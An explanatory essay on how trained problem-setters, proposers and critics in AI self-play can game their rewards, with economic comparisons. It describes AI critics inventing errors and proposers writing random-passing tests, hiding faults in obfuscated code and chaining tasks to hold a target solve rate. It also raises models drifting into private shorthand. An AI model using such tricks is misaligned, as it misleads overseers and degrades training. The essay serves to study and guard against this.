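Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024), in *No Regrets*, found this sort of error in practice. Their learner was a simulated robot that navigates around obstacles using laser range readings. They collected 2,500 environments, spread evenly across the robot's success rates from never solved to always solved, and compared two common regret estimates with those rates. The estimate described above rose slightly with success and had no correlation with how mixed the robot's results were. The other, which averages how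 far results exceeded predictions, was only a little better at identifying environments the robot solved sometimes. Most of the environments these methods stored for training were ones the robot could already solve.

Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot predicts its own returns badly because it sees so little of its surroundings. These methods select from random environments, so no opponent was exploiting the error. But a trained builder rewarded for the same estimate would gain by making mazes that look hopeless but are easy. The learner would complete them, and the builder would earn its reward from the error in the learner's forecast.

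True regret did much better than the estimates. In the single-robot task, Rutherford and colleagues scored environments by the robot's failure rate and let the method choose only solvable ones, which makes the score close to true regret. The resulting robot was among the best. When they also allowed unsolvable environments, the same score worked badly because it then just rewarded failure.

Their repair is to choose environments that the learner solves sometimes but not always. This avoids the unreliable predictions, and it produced better results than the existing regret methods in all four test settings, particularly in the environments where each learner did worst. It requires extra attempts, and as designed it works only for tasks with a clear success or failure. It also doesn't solve the problem of the doors, which would still be chosen because a learner that tosses a coin solves them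 half the time.

Beukman and colleagues say irreducible regret is less of a problem while methods measure regret badly, and they expect it to matter more as the measurements improve.

### True events and false odds

Even with an accurate measure of regret, choosing a learner's environments can teach it the wrong odds. Jiang, Dennis and colleagues demonstrate this in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) with a game in which an AI learner passes through up to eight rooms and then eats either an apple or a banana. Only one earns a reward, and the learner can't tell which. The apple earns 3 in 70 percent of games, and the banana earns 10 in the other 30 percent.

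Always eating the apple earns 0.7 × 3 = 2.1 on average, and always eating the banana earns 0.3 × 10 = 3. The banana is the better choice unless the apple is right more than about 77 percent (10/13) of the time. If a selection method raised the apple's share from 70 to 80 percent, the learner would have good reason to switch to apples and would then do worse in the real game.

A method that selects games for high regret picks those in which the fruit the learner currently favours is wrong. The share of apple games therefore swung back and forth, and the learner did worse than one trained on random games. Jiang and colleagues fixed this by drawing the correct fruit at its true odds and letting the method choose only the rooms. The learner then settled on the banana.

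That repair has a drawback when the learner needs practice with the hidden fact. In a second experiment, the learner drove a racing car on tracks with invisible patches of black ice, where it couldn't brake or accelerate. Ice covered about 6 percent of each track on average. If the method has to sample ice at its true rate, the learner gets little practice on it.

Jiang and colleagues therefore developed SAMPLR, a method that copies the car's position and speed into a second simulator at each moment. It then redraws the ice on the track ahead at realistic odds, given how much ice the car has met so far. The learner's next reward comes from this second simulator. This way, the method can put the learner in rare situations while the consequences of its decisions still follow the true odds.

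The table shows average scores on Formula 1 tracks, where higher is better.

| Icy share of track | Random tracks | Tracks chosen for regret | Chosen for regret, ice at true odds | SAMPLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 6% | 581 | 543 | 618 | 616 |
| 20% | 332 | 323 | 363 | 393 |
| 40% | 95 | 43 | 75 | 195 |
| 60% | −76 | −115 | −79 | −1 |

The regret-seeking method showed the learner less ice than random tracks would have, because clear tracks allow higher scores and so leave more room for regret. A designer might easily have guessed the opposite, that the method would show the learner too much ice and make it timid. Even a designer who knows that selection distorts the odds may not know in which direction.

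This kind of selection resembles deceiving someone with true but selected evidence. Every patch of ice was really there in the simulation, and every reward followed the rules. The learner goes wrong because it treats the events it meets as a fair sample. Carroll and colleagues similarly describe keeping someone off a plane with reports of real crashes, and Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary also gave people only true feedback in the two-square task. The resemblance is in the effect on the learner, since Jiang and colleagues' selection method was not designed to mislead it.

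The distortion matters only when the learner can't work out the hidden fact. A chess trainee who has met too many knight forks may waste time looking for them but can always check the board, whereas a poker trainee can't check the other player's cards. Suppose a coach bets the size of the pot and is bluffing 60 percent of the time, while the opponents the trainee will meet elsewhere bluff 20 percent of the time. If the pot is one unit, a call risks one unit to win two, so calling the coach earns an average of 0.6 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 = 0.8 units. Calling the others earns an average of 0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4 units, which is a loss.

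A coach can tell a human trainee how often it bluffs, and the trainee can allow for that. SAMPLR makes a similar correction for an AI learner through the rewards. The designer must know the true odds and have a simulator they can reset at will. Jiang and colleagues had both, along with a perfect copy of the simulator. They also assume that the method never excludes an environment altogether. Beukman and colleagues object that an opponent seeking regret can exclude environments by choosing only doors.

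## Rewarding problems the learner fails to solve

Rewarding regret requires an estimate of the best score the learner could have got. Designers who train language models to write problems for each other usually don't use such an estimate. They reward the problem-setter for the learner's failures and add a rule against problems the learner never solves.

Researchers call this arrangement proposer-solver self-play. The *proposer* is the opponent and the *solver* is the learner, and both usually start from the same language model. A round of training has four steps.

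1. The proposer writes a batch of problems.
2. An automatic check throws out invalid ones, such as programs that crash.
3. The solver attempts each remaining problem several times, and a checker marks each attempt right or wrong.
4. The training algorithm rewards the solver for right answers, and the proposer according to the solve rate.

In Zhao and colleagues' system, the solver has to predict what a short Python program will output, find an input that produces a given output, or write a program that turns given inputs into given outputs. Python runs each program to find the true output, so the proposer can't supply a false answer.

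In *SWE-growth*, Liang, Huang and colleagues (2026) explain why a problem is of little use if the solver always or never solves it. Many training algorithms compare the solver's attempts at a problem and reinforce the better ones, so they have nothing to reinforce if every attempt gets the same score.

### The solve rate that earns most

Suppose the solver makes 8 attempts at each problem, and the proposer earns 1 minus the solve rate whenever that rate is strictly between 0 and 1, and nothing otherwise. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the proposer's expected reward is

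(1 − p) − (1 − p)⁸

The first term is the average share of failures. The second subtracts the cases where all eight attempts fail, because the proposer gets 0 for those instead of 1.

| Chance that an attempt succeeds | Proposer's expected reward |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.07 |
| 10% | 0.47 |
| 20% | 0.63 |
| 26% | 0.65 |
| 50% | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.20 |

The reward peaks at about 0.65, when p is near 26 percent, and exceeds 0.6 for any p between 17 and 37 percent. With more attempts, the peak moves to a lower p, from 37 percent with 4 attempts to about 6 percent with 64, because a very hard problem is then more likely to be solved at least once.

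In Wei and colleagues' bug-planting system, the proposer's reward is −0.8 if every repair attempt fails or every one succeeds, and 1 − 1.8s otherwise, where s is the solve rate. With 8 attempts, its expected reward is 1.8 times the expression above, minus 0.8, so it peaks at the same solve rate. Wei and colleagues put that peak at around 20 percent.

*R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) uses a higher target. Its proposer writes maths questions and gets the most reward when half of the solver's answers to a question match the solver's most common answer.

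Each of the three rewards is highest at a particular failure rate, regardless of why the solver fails. As with regret, a type of problem the solver can learn to solve brings the proposer less reward as the solver practices. If the solver's success rate p rises from 26 to 80 percent, the proposer's expected reward falls from 0.65 to 0.20. If success depends on luck, practice doesn't raise p, and the proposer can keep receiving 0.65.

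The proposer can earn a high reward for unsuitable problems even when the marking is correct. Suppose it writes a program that puts a number through a thousand rounds of scrambling arithmetic and then prints 1, 2, 3 or 4. The program runs, it always gives the same output for the same input, and Python marks every answer correctly. But a language model can't reliably do that much arithmetic without running the program, so it guesses and is right about a quarter of the time, which is almost exactly the solve rate that earns the proposer the most. As with the two doors, the solver's errors fail the answerability test.

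### How a very capable proposer could cheat

In an appendix, Wei and colleagues analyse what a sufficiently intelligent proposer could do. The simplest of the several tricks they describe is a test that passes at random.

A designer could try to stop that trick by running each test twice and rejecting any test whose results differ. The proposer could then write a test that calculates a scrambled number from the text of the solver's code and uses that number to decide whether the code passes. The same code always gets the same result, but eight different repairs get effectively random results. If the designer also requires the original, bug-free code to pass, the proposer can add an exception for it.

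Setting the tests in advance doesn't solve the problem either. The proposer could plant a fault that makes the program itself fail at random, then rewrite the whole codebase so obscurely that the solver can't find the fault. The solver's best response would be to leave the code unchanged.

Wei and colleagues discuss this as a dominant strategy, meaning one that gives the proposer its highest reward whatever the solver does. They admit in a footnote that the hidden fault doesn't strictly qualify, because the solver could still make the code worse, though it has no reason to.

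In the last strategy, which involves no randomness, a "tunnel-vision" proposer finds one kind of task whose difficulty it can adjust and sets only that kind. With long multiplication, for example, it can add digits whenever the solver improves. It can also chain problems together and require the solver to get them all right. If the solver gets 80 percent of some type of question right, it will solve a chain of six about 26 percent of the time (0.8⁶). If practice raises its accuracy to 90 percent, the proposer can lengthen the chain to 13, which brings the solve rate back to about 25 percent.

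By the earlier criteria, these errors expose a real weakness, since the solver is bad at multiplying very long numbers. But the solver practises little else, and a designer who looks only at the solve rate can't tell these problems from a varied set.

Like the random test, these tricks are theoretical, and Wei and colleagues don't report seeing them. They add that even a superintelligent proposer might not design such strategies if it were unaware of its own situation. Their model may also have learned too little from the solve-rate reward to discover these tricks. The results were almost as good when they replaced that reward with one that checked only whether a bug was valid, and they suspect that a single noisy number contains too little information about what makes a bug hard.

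They recommend three precautions:

- base the problems on large and varied real material, such as code repositories or documents;
- keep the proposer close to the behaviour that its original instructions produced, and stop training before it reaches the tunnel-vision strategy;
- don't use self-play to improve a model's natural language without continued exposure to human language, since two copies of a model could drift into a shorthand that only they understand.

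The second precaution, keeping the proposer from changing much, is unusual because more self-play is normally better in chess or Go. It also limits how much the proposer can adapt to the solver's weaknesses.

### When the solver's own answers do the marking

Python can check a program's output but not the answer to every maths question written in words. In *Self-Questioning Language Models*, Chen, Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) treat the solver's most common answer as correct for arithmetic and algebra. They argue against asking the proposer for the answer because the proposer and solver usually start from the same model, so there is no reason to trust one over the other.

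Huang and colleagues do the same with ten answers per question. If a is the share of answers that match the most common one, the proposer earns

1 − 2 × |a − 0.5|

minus a penalty for writing questions that resemble others in the same batch.

This reward favours ambiguous questions. Suppose the proposer asks how many days there are between Monday and Friday. In ten attempts, the solver answers "four" five times, "three" four times and "five" once. Half of the answers match the most common one, so the proposer earns the maximum reward. If the question reaches the next stage, the training algorithm rewards the solver for answering "four" but not "three", although both are reasonable.

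Huang and colleagues try to filter out bad questions by training the solver only on questions where between three and seven of the ten answers agree. They argue that very low agreement often means a question is ambiguous or badly posed. Without the filter, their model's average score on tests of general reasoning was 26.7 instead of 31.2. But the filter keeps the question about Monday and Friday, as it would most questions with two sensible readings.

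The labels used to train the solver become less accurate as training continues. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that the share of correct labels in R-Zero falls from 79 to 63 percent. In VisPlay, a similar method for models that answer questions about images, the estimated share falls from 72 to 61 percent over three rounds.

These figures could have arisen without either proposer cheating, because an honest proposer also writes harder questions as it improves, and a model's most common answer to a hard question is more likely to be wrong. The reward doesn't distinguish between questions that are hard and questions that are ambiguous, so the designer would have to read them to find out which kind produced the figures.

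R-Zero still worked at first, raising the average score of a model with 4 billion parameters on maths tests by about 6.5 points. But with further rounds, models of every size that Huang and colleagues tried got worse. The smallest, with 0.6 billion parameters, peaked after one round, while the 4-billion model improved for three. The worsening labels are a plausible cause, though other things also change from round to round.

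For programming problems, Chen and colleagues had the proposer write five tests per problem and gave it a point if the solver's program passed some but not all of them. A proposer could earn the point by writing four correct tests and one wrong one, because every correct program would then pass four of the five. Their model still improved from 32 to 39 percent on a set of competition programming problems, so the tests it wrote must have been good enough to learn from.

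### Valid theorems that teach little

In Lean, a programming language for formal mathematics, a computer program checks every step of a proof, which removes the doubts about marking. A false theorem earns the proposer nothing, because no attempt to prove it can succeed. Even so, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) found in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* that their proposer learned to earn its reward with problems of little use.

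The researchers started with 3,323 hard problems and wanted the solver to prove as many as possible. For each problem still unsolved, the proposer wrote a related theorem that was supposed to be easier, and the solver made eight attempts at it. The proposer's reward was 1 minus the solve rate, or zero if every attempt failed or the theorem was among the easiest 30 percent of the batch. In the full method, a third copy of the model, called the Guide, also scored each theorem for relevance and clarity, and the researchers multiplied the proposer's reward by that score.

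Without the Guide, the proposer's theorems became long and convoluted. More than 80 percent eventually had conclusions that joined several statements with "or", compared with fewer than 10 percent of the original problems. The average conclusion was nearly ten times as long. Proving "A or B" only requires proving A, so a proposer can keep adding alternatives without adding much mathematics. The theorems were provable and the marking was correct, so these weren't manufactured mistakes, but practice on them did little to help the solver with the problems the researchers cared about.

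The proposer without the Guide produced many more solvable theorems than the one with it, so a designer who counted usable problems would have preferred the version without the Guide, even though it was worse.

The damage was modest. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate the share of problems the solver would eventually prove. The estimate was 67.1 percent with the Guide and 65.5 percent without it. They advise caution about differences smaller than 1.1 points, and this one is 1.6 points. The version with the Guide was also ahead throughout the run, which makes the difference more convincing.

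When the researchers never trained the proposer, the solver soon mastered the kinds of theorem the proposer wrote, and ended up worse than with the proposer that gamed its reward. Keeping a proposer close to its original behaviour, as Wei and colleagues recommend, can therefore do more harm than the gaming it prevents. But when Bailey and colleagues removed both the Guide and the unsolved problems and just asked for interesting theorems, the solver did no better than it did without self-play. Showing the proposer what the solver needed to learn seems to have mattered more than the Guide.

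The Guide's success against "or" is also less impressive than it looks, because the Guide penalised the exact fault that the researchers then measured. During a long trial run, the researchers read the theorems, noted flaws and instructed the Guide to mark them down. The resulting rubric gives up to five points for relevance, up to two for a simple conclusion and one for having no unnecessary assumptions, but a total of zero if the conclusion contains several unrelated alternatives. A proposer that found a different trick might need a different rubric. Bailey and colleagues expect that the Guide will have to learn before the method can solve the hardest problems, and the designer would then have to design a good reward for the Guide too.

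The collapse became clear only after the solver had made about 4 million attempts. Bailey and colleagues say they saw it because they trained for longer than earlier researchers. If a shorter experiment finds no gaming, the proposer may not have had time to learn it.

They also found that the proposer's reward depends on how consistent the solver is. With a different training algorithm, the solver began to answer each problem nearly the same way every time. Most solve rates moved to 0 or 1, so the proposer earned almost no reward and stopped learning. Conversely, the proposer can earn as much from a problem the solver merely answers inconsistently as from one at the edge of the solver's ability.

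### What validity checks let through

A *validity gate* is a set of conditions that a problem must meet before it can earn any reward. In one of the more thorough gates, used by Wei and colleagues, the chosen tests must pass on the original code, and some must fail once the bug is in place. For each file the proposer changed, the gate restores only that file and checks that at least one failing test now passes. This stops the proposer from padding a bug with irrelevant changes.

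The system also restores the original test files before grading a repair, so the solver can't pass by altering them. But the proposer still writes the script that runs the tests and the program that reads their results. In principle, it could add randomness to either.

The gate doesn't measure whether a bug is worth fixing. When Wei and colleagues simply asked for bugs, their model tended to make trivial one-line changes, such as setting a variable to 1 instead of 0. They got better bugs by telling it to remove large pieces of code or undo past changes to the project. The solve-rate reward probably didn't cause the trivial bugs, because a proposer earns little from problems that are easy to solve.

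A valid problem can also be too hard for the learner to learn anything from it. Liang and colleagues had a model make four repair attempts at each planted bug and analysed 63 such groups. Every attempt failed in 47 groups and succeeded in 3, and only 13 groups contained both successes and failures.

A stronger model, the teacher, fixed 17 of the 47 bugs at least once in four attempts, so those bugs were solvable, but Zhao and colleagues' rule would have given the proposer no reward for them. The other 30 may have been impossible or just too hard for both models. The weaker model then trained briefly on the teacher's repairs and was retested on five bugs it had previously failed to fix every time. It could now fix three of them some of the time.

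Liang and colleagues therefore reward the proposer for bugs on which the teacher does better than the learner. This reward resembles regret, with the teacher as the second agent. After three rounds, their learner fixed 31.7 percent of the problems in a standard software test, compared with 29.1 percent for one trained by self-play without a teacher.

Comparing the learner with a teacher reduces the reward from cheating but doesn't rule cheating out. Suppose a hidden random fault gives every repair a 50% chance of passing, no matter who attempts it. If the teacher and learner each made four attempts, the teacher would beat the learner by enough to earn the proposer its reward about a third of the time.

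When a problem is written in words, the wording may also not match the formal version that the checker uses. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play*, by Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), trains a model on planning problems such as deciding how much of each product a factory should make. The proposer writes a description in words, a mathematical version and a program that solves it. The validity gate requires that the software can read the mathematical version and find a best solution to it. These requirements don't test whether the mathematical version matches the description. If the description says "at least 40 chairs" and the mathematical version says "at most 40", a solver that reads the description correctly could get no credit for its answer.

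Rewarding failures would encourage such mismatches, as long as the solver sometimes gave the intended answer. This proposer has less incentive to produce them because most of its reward depends on mathematical structure, such as how many constraints share variables. The researchers adjust the target to match problems of medium difficulty for the current solver and report better results than with a reward based on the solve rate.

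*Grounding* ties the problems to material that the proposer didn't write. The 2025 paper *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* describes R-Few, a method that shows the proposer a few questions written by people and trains the solver on a mixture of human and generated questions. Another system, SPICE, draws its questions and answers from a large collection of documents.

Real documents make it harder for a proposer to invent false facts or to set only long multiplication problems, but they don't ensure that a question is fair. If the solver can't see the document, the proposer can ask for an attendance figure from a match report, and the solver can only guess. Real code has similar limits, since Wei and colleagues' proposer made its one-line changes in real projects. A large codebase also gives a capable proposer more places to hide a fault.

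## Paying tutors and critics for each correction

Volunteer firefighters at Santa Croce Camerina in Sicily were paid only when they went out on a call, at around 10 euros an hour according to the Italian news agency ANSA (2017). One squad went out 120 times while another went out 40 times. According to *Operazione "Efesto"* (Polizia di Stato, 2017), a statement by the Italian state police, members of the busy squad were creating the calls. Some rang the emergency number themselves or asked relatives to do it. They often reported stray animals, because an animal could have wandered off by the time anyone checked. In the worst cases they allegedly set fire to rubbish bins and fields, then went back to the station and waited for the alarm. The police report that nearly all 15 suspects admitted responsibility under questioning, but this is not a court's finding.

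A tutor or critic that earns a point for each correction has the same incentive to manipulate the learner, because it earns more points when the learner makes more mistakes. The learner may be a pupil with a tutor or a language model with a critic.

### A ledger of corrections

Suppose a pupil starts a 10-lesson course with 5 misconceptions about fractions. An honest tutor corrects all of them in the first lesson and earns 5 points. Another tutor does the same, but then plants 3 new misconceptions in each of the 9 remaining lessons and corrects them before the lesson ends. This tutor earns 5 + 9 × 3 = 32 points.

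Both pupils finish with no misconceptions, so a final examination can't tell the tutors apart. Tests between lessons wouldn't help either, because nothing planted survives that long. The difference appears only in the bookkeeping:

C = (M₀ − M₁) + N + I

C is the number of corrections the tutor earns points for, and M₀ and M₁ are the numbers of misconceptions at the start and end of the course. N is the number of misconceptions that appear or come back during the course, and I is the number of corrections to things that were never wrong. Only M₀ − M₁ measures improvement, and it is 5 for both pupils. For the dishonest tutor, N is 27.

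A tutor can earn undeserved points in three ways:

- *Causing errors.* The tutor tells the pupil that multiplying always makes a number bigger, lets the pupil apply this to ½ × 6, and then corrects it.
- *Inventing errors.* The tutor marks a sound method as wrong and records a correction when the pupil switches to another one.
- *Repairing partially.* The tutor gives the pupil a rule that works for this week's exercises but doesn't explain it, so the old mistake returns.

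| Tutor | Points in lesson 1 | Points in lessons 2–10 | Total | Misconceptions at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Causes and removes 3 errors a lesson | 5 | 27 | 32 | 0 |
| Invents 3 errors a lesson | 5 | 27 | 32 | 0 |
| Repairs 2 of the 5 so that they return each week | 5 | 18 | 23 | 0 on the last day, 2 a week later |

Delaying the examination by a week would catch the partial repairs but not the other two.

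A high N doesn't prove that a tutor is dishonest. A tutor who moves on to decimals will meet misconceptions about decimals, and good teachers sometimes plant errors knowingly. Many tell young children that they can't take 5 from 3, then correct this when they introduce negative numbers. A planted misconception fails the criterion of prior disposition, but once the pupil holds it, it looks the same as any other misconception.

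Of these three behaviors, researchers have clearly observed only AI critics inventing errors. The other two, causing errors in order to correct them and leaving repairs unfinished in order to repeat them, are predictions based on the reward. Language models have some of the necessary abilities. Wei and colleagues' model plants bugs in code because its designers told it to, and the models in the FlipFlop experiment often gave up right answers when challenged.

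A critic could exploit that last habit without knowing anything about the subject. The hypothetical model abandons 20 percent of its right answers when challenged and corrects 40 percent of its wrong ones. If these rates stay the same however often the critic asks, repeated challenges lower the model's accuracy from 80 percent to about 67 percent, where as many answers go from right to wrong as from wrong to right. The critic is then credited with about 13 corrections for every 100 challenges, for as long as it keeps asking.

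*ReCrit* makes this less attractive by rewarding or penalizing all four outcomes. Turning a wrong answer right brings the largest reward, and turning a right answer wrong brings the heaviest penalty. A right answer that stays right brings a smaller reward, and a wrong answer that stays wrong brings a weak penalty. If the penalty for spoiling an answer is at least as large as the reward for correcting one, a tutor gains nothing by doing both. But the penalty applies only to damage done between the two answers that the designer marks. A tutor that misleads a pupil earlier, in unmarked conversation, would still receive the full reward for the correction.

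### Critics that invent errors

A bounty on reported errors works only if somebody can tell real reports from false ones. In 2024, McAleese and colleagues made this easier by having contractors insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug as if they had found it in a review. People rating the critiques could then check whether a critic had found the known bug.

The trained critics caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced human reviewers. For ChatGPT's own bugs, raters preferred the critics' critiques to human ones 63 percent of the time. But the models that reported more nonexistent bugs also caught more real ones, since a longer list of complaints is more likely to include a real bug.

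McAleese and colleagues could adjust this balance after training. For each program, they generated 28 candidate critiques and picked the one with the highest value of

predicted rating + L × number of passages criticised

A larger L favours longer critiques, which catch more bugs but also report more that don't exist. The researchers did not know which value of L would be best for training the next model. People who edited a critic's comments made fewer false claims than the critic did alone, but more than people working without it. The researchers described the rate of invented bugs as "still quite high" even after training.

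They also ran a critic on ChatGPT answers that a human rater had called flawless. When it reported a problem, they asked people to review the answer again with the critique in front of them, and in 24 percent of cases the reviewers lowered the rating substantially. Without a critique, a second rater did so only 6 percent of the time. The critic was probably finding real faults that the first rater had missed, but some reviewers may also have believed a false criticism, and these percentages don't measure how many did.

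How much false criticism a reward encourages depends on how often raters fall for it. Suppose a critic earns 1 point for each claim a rater accepts and loses k points for each claim a rater rejects. If raters accept a share a of false claims, a false claim earns on average

a − (1 − a) × k

so inventing errors pays whenever k is less than a ÷ (1 − a).

| False claims that raters accept | Penalty needed to stop them paying |
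|---|---|
| 10% | 0.11 |
| 30% | 0.43 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 80% | 4 |

With no penalty, every invented error has a positive expected reward. But a heavy penalty also discourages critics from reporting real bugs. With a penalty of 4, reporting a real bug has a positive expected reward only if raters are more than 80 percent likely to accept the report. The penalty has to be heaviest for obscure claims, where raters are worst at telling real faults from false ones.

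### A second check on the criticisms

A critic can invent errors even when experts have marked every example it trains on. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, describe how this could happen with their own reward. They were training a language model, which they call the verifier, to mark mathematical proofs. It first lists the problems it has found and then gives the proof a score of 1 if it is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors or omissions, or 0 if it is fatally flawed. Mathematicians had already scored the training proofs on the same scale. As long as the verifier kept to the required format, its reward was

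1 − |verifier's score − mathematicians' score|

Suppose step 4 of a proof divides by a number that might be zero, and the mathematicians score the proof 0.5. A verifier that also scores it 0.5, but lists a problem in step 2, which is correct, receives the full reward because the reward doesn't depend on whether the listed problems exist.

Shao and colleagues therefore trained a second model, the meta-verifier, to grade the verifier's analyses. It reads the proof and the analysis, then judges whether the reported problems are real and whether they justify the score. Mathematicians rated a sample of analyses to provide its training data. The verifier's new reward multiplied the old one by the meta-verifier's grade, so a correct score based on an imaginary problem could now earn zero reward.

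On proofs held back from training, the average quality rating of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and its scores were as accurate as before. However, the meta-verifier gave those ratings, and training had just rewarded the verifier for getting high ratings from it. The average would probably have risen even if the verifier had only learned what the meta-verifier rates highly.

Evidence from the finished system is more independent. Human experts marked its proofs for the 2024 Putnam competition, a contest for North American undergraduates, and gave them 118 points out of 120. The best human contestant scored 90. The system had used its own criticisms to choose and revise these proofs, so many of the criticisms must have been useful. But the score reflects the whole system, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the second check.

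A second check is practical because examining a claimed fault is easier than finding one. Shao and colleagues relied on this to label new proofs automatically. The verifier analysed each proof several times, and the meta-verifier voted on every problem the verifier reported. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely, and the researchers report that its labels agreed well with experts' labels.

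Repeated analysis would be risky without the votes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each analysis of a sound proof has a 10 percent chance of reporting a false problem. Eight independent analyses would produce at least one false report 57 percent of the time (1 − 0.9⁸). If voting removed nine in ten false reports, the chance that at least one remains would fall to about 8 percent (1 − 0.99⁸).

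The same system also shows how to keep a model from causing errors in order to report them. One part of it writes a proof and then criticises its own work. Its reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times a mark for the self-criticism. A perfect proof with an accurate self-assessment earns 1. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the model admits that it is worthless and 0 if the model calls it perfect. The model therefore earns more by admitting faults than by hiding them, and most by avoiding them. If it were given a point for each fault it admitted, it would earn more by making faults and admitting them than by avoiding them.

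### Rewarding what happens after the criticism

Several critic-training methods from 2026 judge criticism by whether it helped. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic to comment on another model's reasoning about whether a post with a picture and text is sarcastic. It sends the comments to a fixed copy of that model and rewards them only if the revision is verifiably better than the original. A comment that changes nothing counts as neutral, so most invented errors would earn no reward.

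A vague comment could still get credit for a correction. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) points out that a right answer may follow a criticism that was irrelevant or had nothing to do with the improvement. With the hypothetical model that corrects 40 percent of its wrong answers when challenged, a critic that wrote "look again" under every answer would get credit for 40 corrections per 100 wrong answers. The paper's method therefore uses a criticism to train the stronger model only if the revised answer is right and the criticism is relevant and useful as guidance.

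Another fix would be to ask for two revisions, one after the critic's comment and one after a bare "look again". If the comment leads to a correct answer 70 percent of the time and the bare prompt 40 percent, the critic should get credit for the 30-point difference. This doubles the number of revisions, which is easy for a language model but usually impossible for a pupil.

Essays and stories have no right answer to check against, so the designer needs a judge. *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation* (2026) compares three rewards for critics of such writing.

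| Reward | What the judge considers | How a critic might still cheat |
|---|---|---|
| Quality of the criticism | The first draft and the criticism | Describe an imaginary fault convincingly |
| Gain in the outcome | The first draft and the revision | Write something vague and take credit for the writer's own improvements |
| Joint score | Both drafts and the criticism | Mislead the judge about whether the fault was real |

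The quality score averages six marks, including marks for how specific and faithful the criticism is. The outcome score is 1 if the revision is better, 0.5 if it is about the same and 0 if it is worse. A critic whose comments change nothing averages 0.5, while one whose bolder comments improve 40 percent of drafts and make the rest worse averages 0.4. The joint score depends on whether the criticism targets a real weakness, whether the writer acts on it and whether that weakness improves. This score gives the critic the fewest ways to exploit it but requires the most from the judge.

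Each of these rewards depends on a single revision. If the same fault returns in the model's next essay, the critic loses nothing and could earn a second reward for correcting it again. A critic that works with one learner for months therefore has an incentive to fix faults only partly. These experiments would not reveal that incentive because they reward one exchange at a time.

### The economics of expert services

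Economists have studied a similar problem in car repair and medicine for decades. When a mechanic recommends a new engine, the driver often can't tell whether the old one only needed oil. Economists call a good or service a *credence good* when the seller knows more than the buyer about what the buyer needs.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer (2006), in *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists*, distinguish three ways the seller can cheat: *undertreatment*, a cheap repair for a serious fault; *overtreatment*, an expensive repair for a minor fault; and *overcharging*, billing for an expensive repair after doing a cheap one. A tutor's partial repairs resemble undertreatment, and invented errors resemble the other two, because the learner receives or pays for a correction it didn't need.

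A driver whose car works after a repair can't tell whether the repair was excessive. The driver discovers the cheating only when the mechanic does a cheap repair for a serious fault and the car still doesn't run. The final examination in the ledger has the same limitation, because it shows only that the pupil now gives the right answers.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer prove that sellers will nonetheless be honest under three conditions:

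- customers are alike, with the same chance of a serious fault and the same benefit from a successful repair;
- a customer who gets a diagnosis from a seller also gets the repair there;
- either the customer can verify which repair the seller did, or the seller is liable for a repair that is too small.

Suppose a minor repair costs the garage €20 and a major one €100. If customers can verify the repair, the garage can't bill for work it hasn't done, but it may still recommend more than the car needs. At prices of €60 and €200, it makes €40 on a minor repair and €100 on a major one, so it will recommend the major one to everybody. At €60 and €140, it makes €40 either way and has no reason to lie. Customers who know the garage's costs can work this out from the price list, so the garage does better by posting equal margins. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that customers know these costs, which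 they admit is a very strong assumption.

With liability alone, the solution is to charge a single price for all repairs. The garage has to fix the car and is paid the same whatever it claims to have found, so it does the cheapest repair that works. If a quarter of cars have the serious fault, competition brings this price down to the average cost, €20 + 0.25 × €80 = €40. If customers have both protections, it is enough that the margin on the major repair is no larger than the margin on the minor one. With neither protection, the garage does the minor repair on every car and charges for the major one.

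In practice, many sellers take advantage of knowing more than their customers. In *What Drives Taxi Drivers?*, Balafoutas, Beck and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in Athens that varied what taxi drivers could infer about their passengers' knowledge and income. Drivers took significantly longer detours with passengers who didn't know the best route. When passengers seemed not to know the local tariffs, the chance of a manipulated bill rose by about fifteen percentage points. Passengers' apparent income made no difference.

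The detours are overtreatment, and the false bills are overcharging. As the theory predicts, drivers changed their method according to what the passenger couldn't check. A trained critic will probably learn to do the same, making false claims where the rater is least able to check them.

A later experiment looked at passengers who had little reason to care about the fare. *Second-Degree Moral Hazard in a Real-World Credence Goods Market*, by Balafoutas, Kerschbamer and Sutter, examines whether sellers do more, or charge more, when they expect the buyer not to mind the cost. Riley (2017) reports in *Credence goods and misbehaviour by unscrupulous sellers* that the experiment involved 400 undercover rides in Athens and that drivers were much more likely to overcharge when they knew somebody else was paying.

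Computer repair shops responded in the same way. Kerschbamer, Neururer and Sutter compared repair bills for customers with and without insurance covering the repair in a field experiment. The average bill was about €70 for uninsured customers and more than 80 percent higher, or over €125, for insured ones.

A learner in training resembles an insured customer, because the designer pays for every correction and the learner usually has no reason to object to unnecessary ones. A language model doesn't flag needless corrections from its critic, and a pupil may even take a long list of corrections as a sign of a thorough tutor.

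### Remedies for a trained critic

The first remedy is to separate diagnosis from repair, as many countries do by keeping doctors from selling the drugs they prescribe. An independent examiner could list the pupil's misconceptions before the course, and the tutor would earn points only for correcting those. Both tutors in the ledger would then earn 5. As with any test of prior disposition, the examiner would have to see the pupil before the tutor does, and would need a new list for each new topic.

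Separation is expensive in a garage because a second mechanic has to take the engine apart again. AI critics can repeat an analysis much more easily, and Shao and colleagues generated 64 analyses for each proof in their most thorough search. But separate programs aren't necessarily independent. An examiner and a tutor that come from the same model may make the same mistakes about what counts as an error. If the examiner's reward also rises with the number of corrections, the examiner has an incentive to report errors that aren't there.

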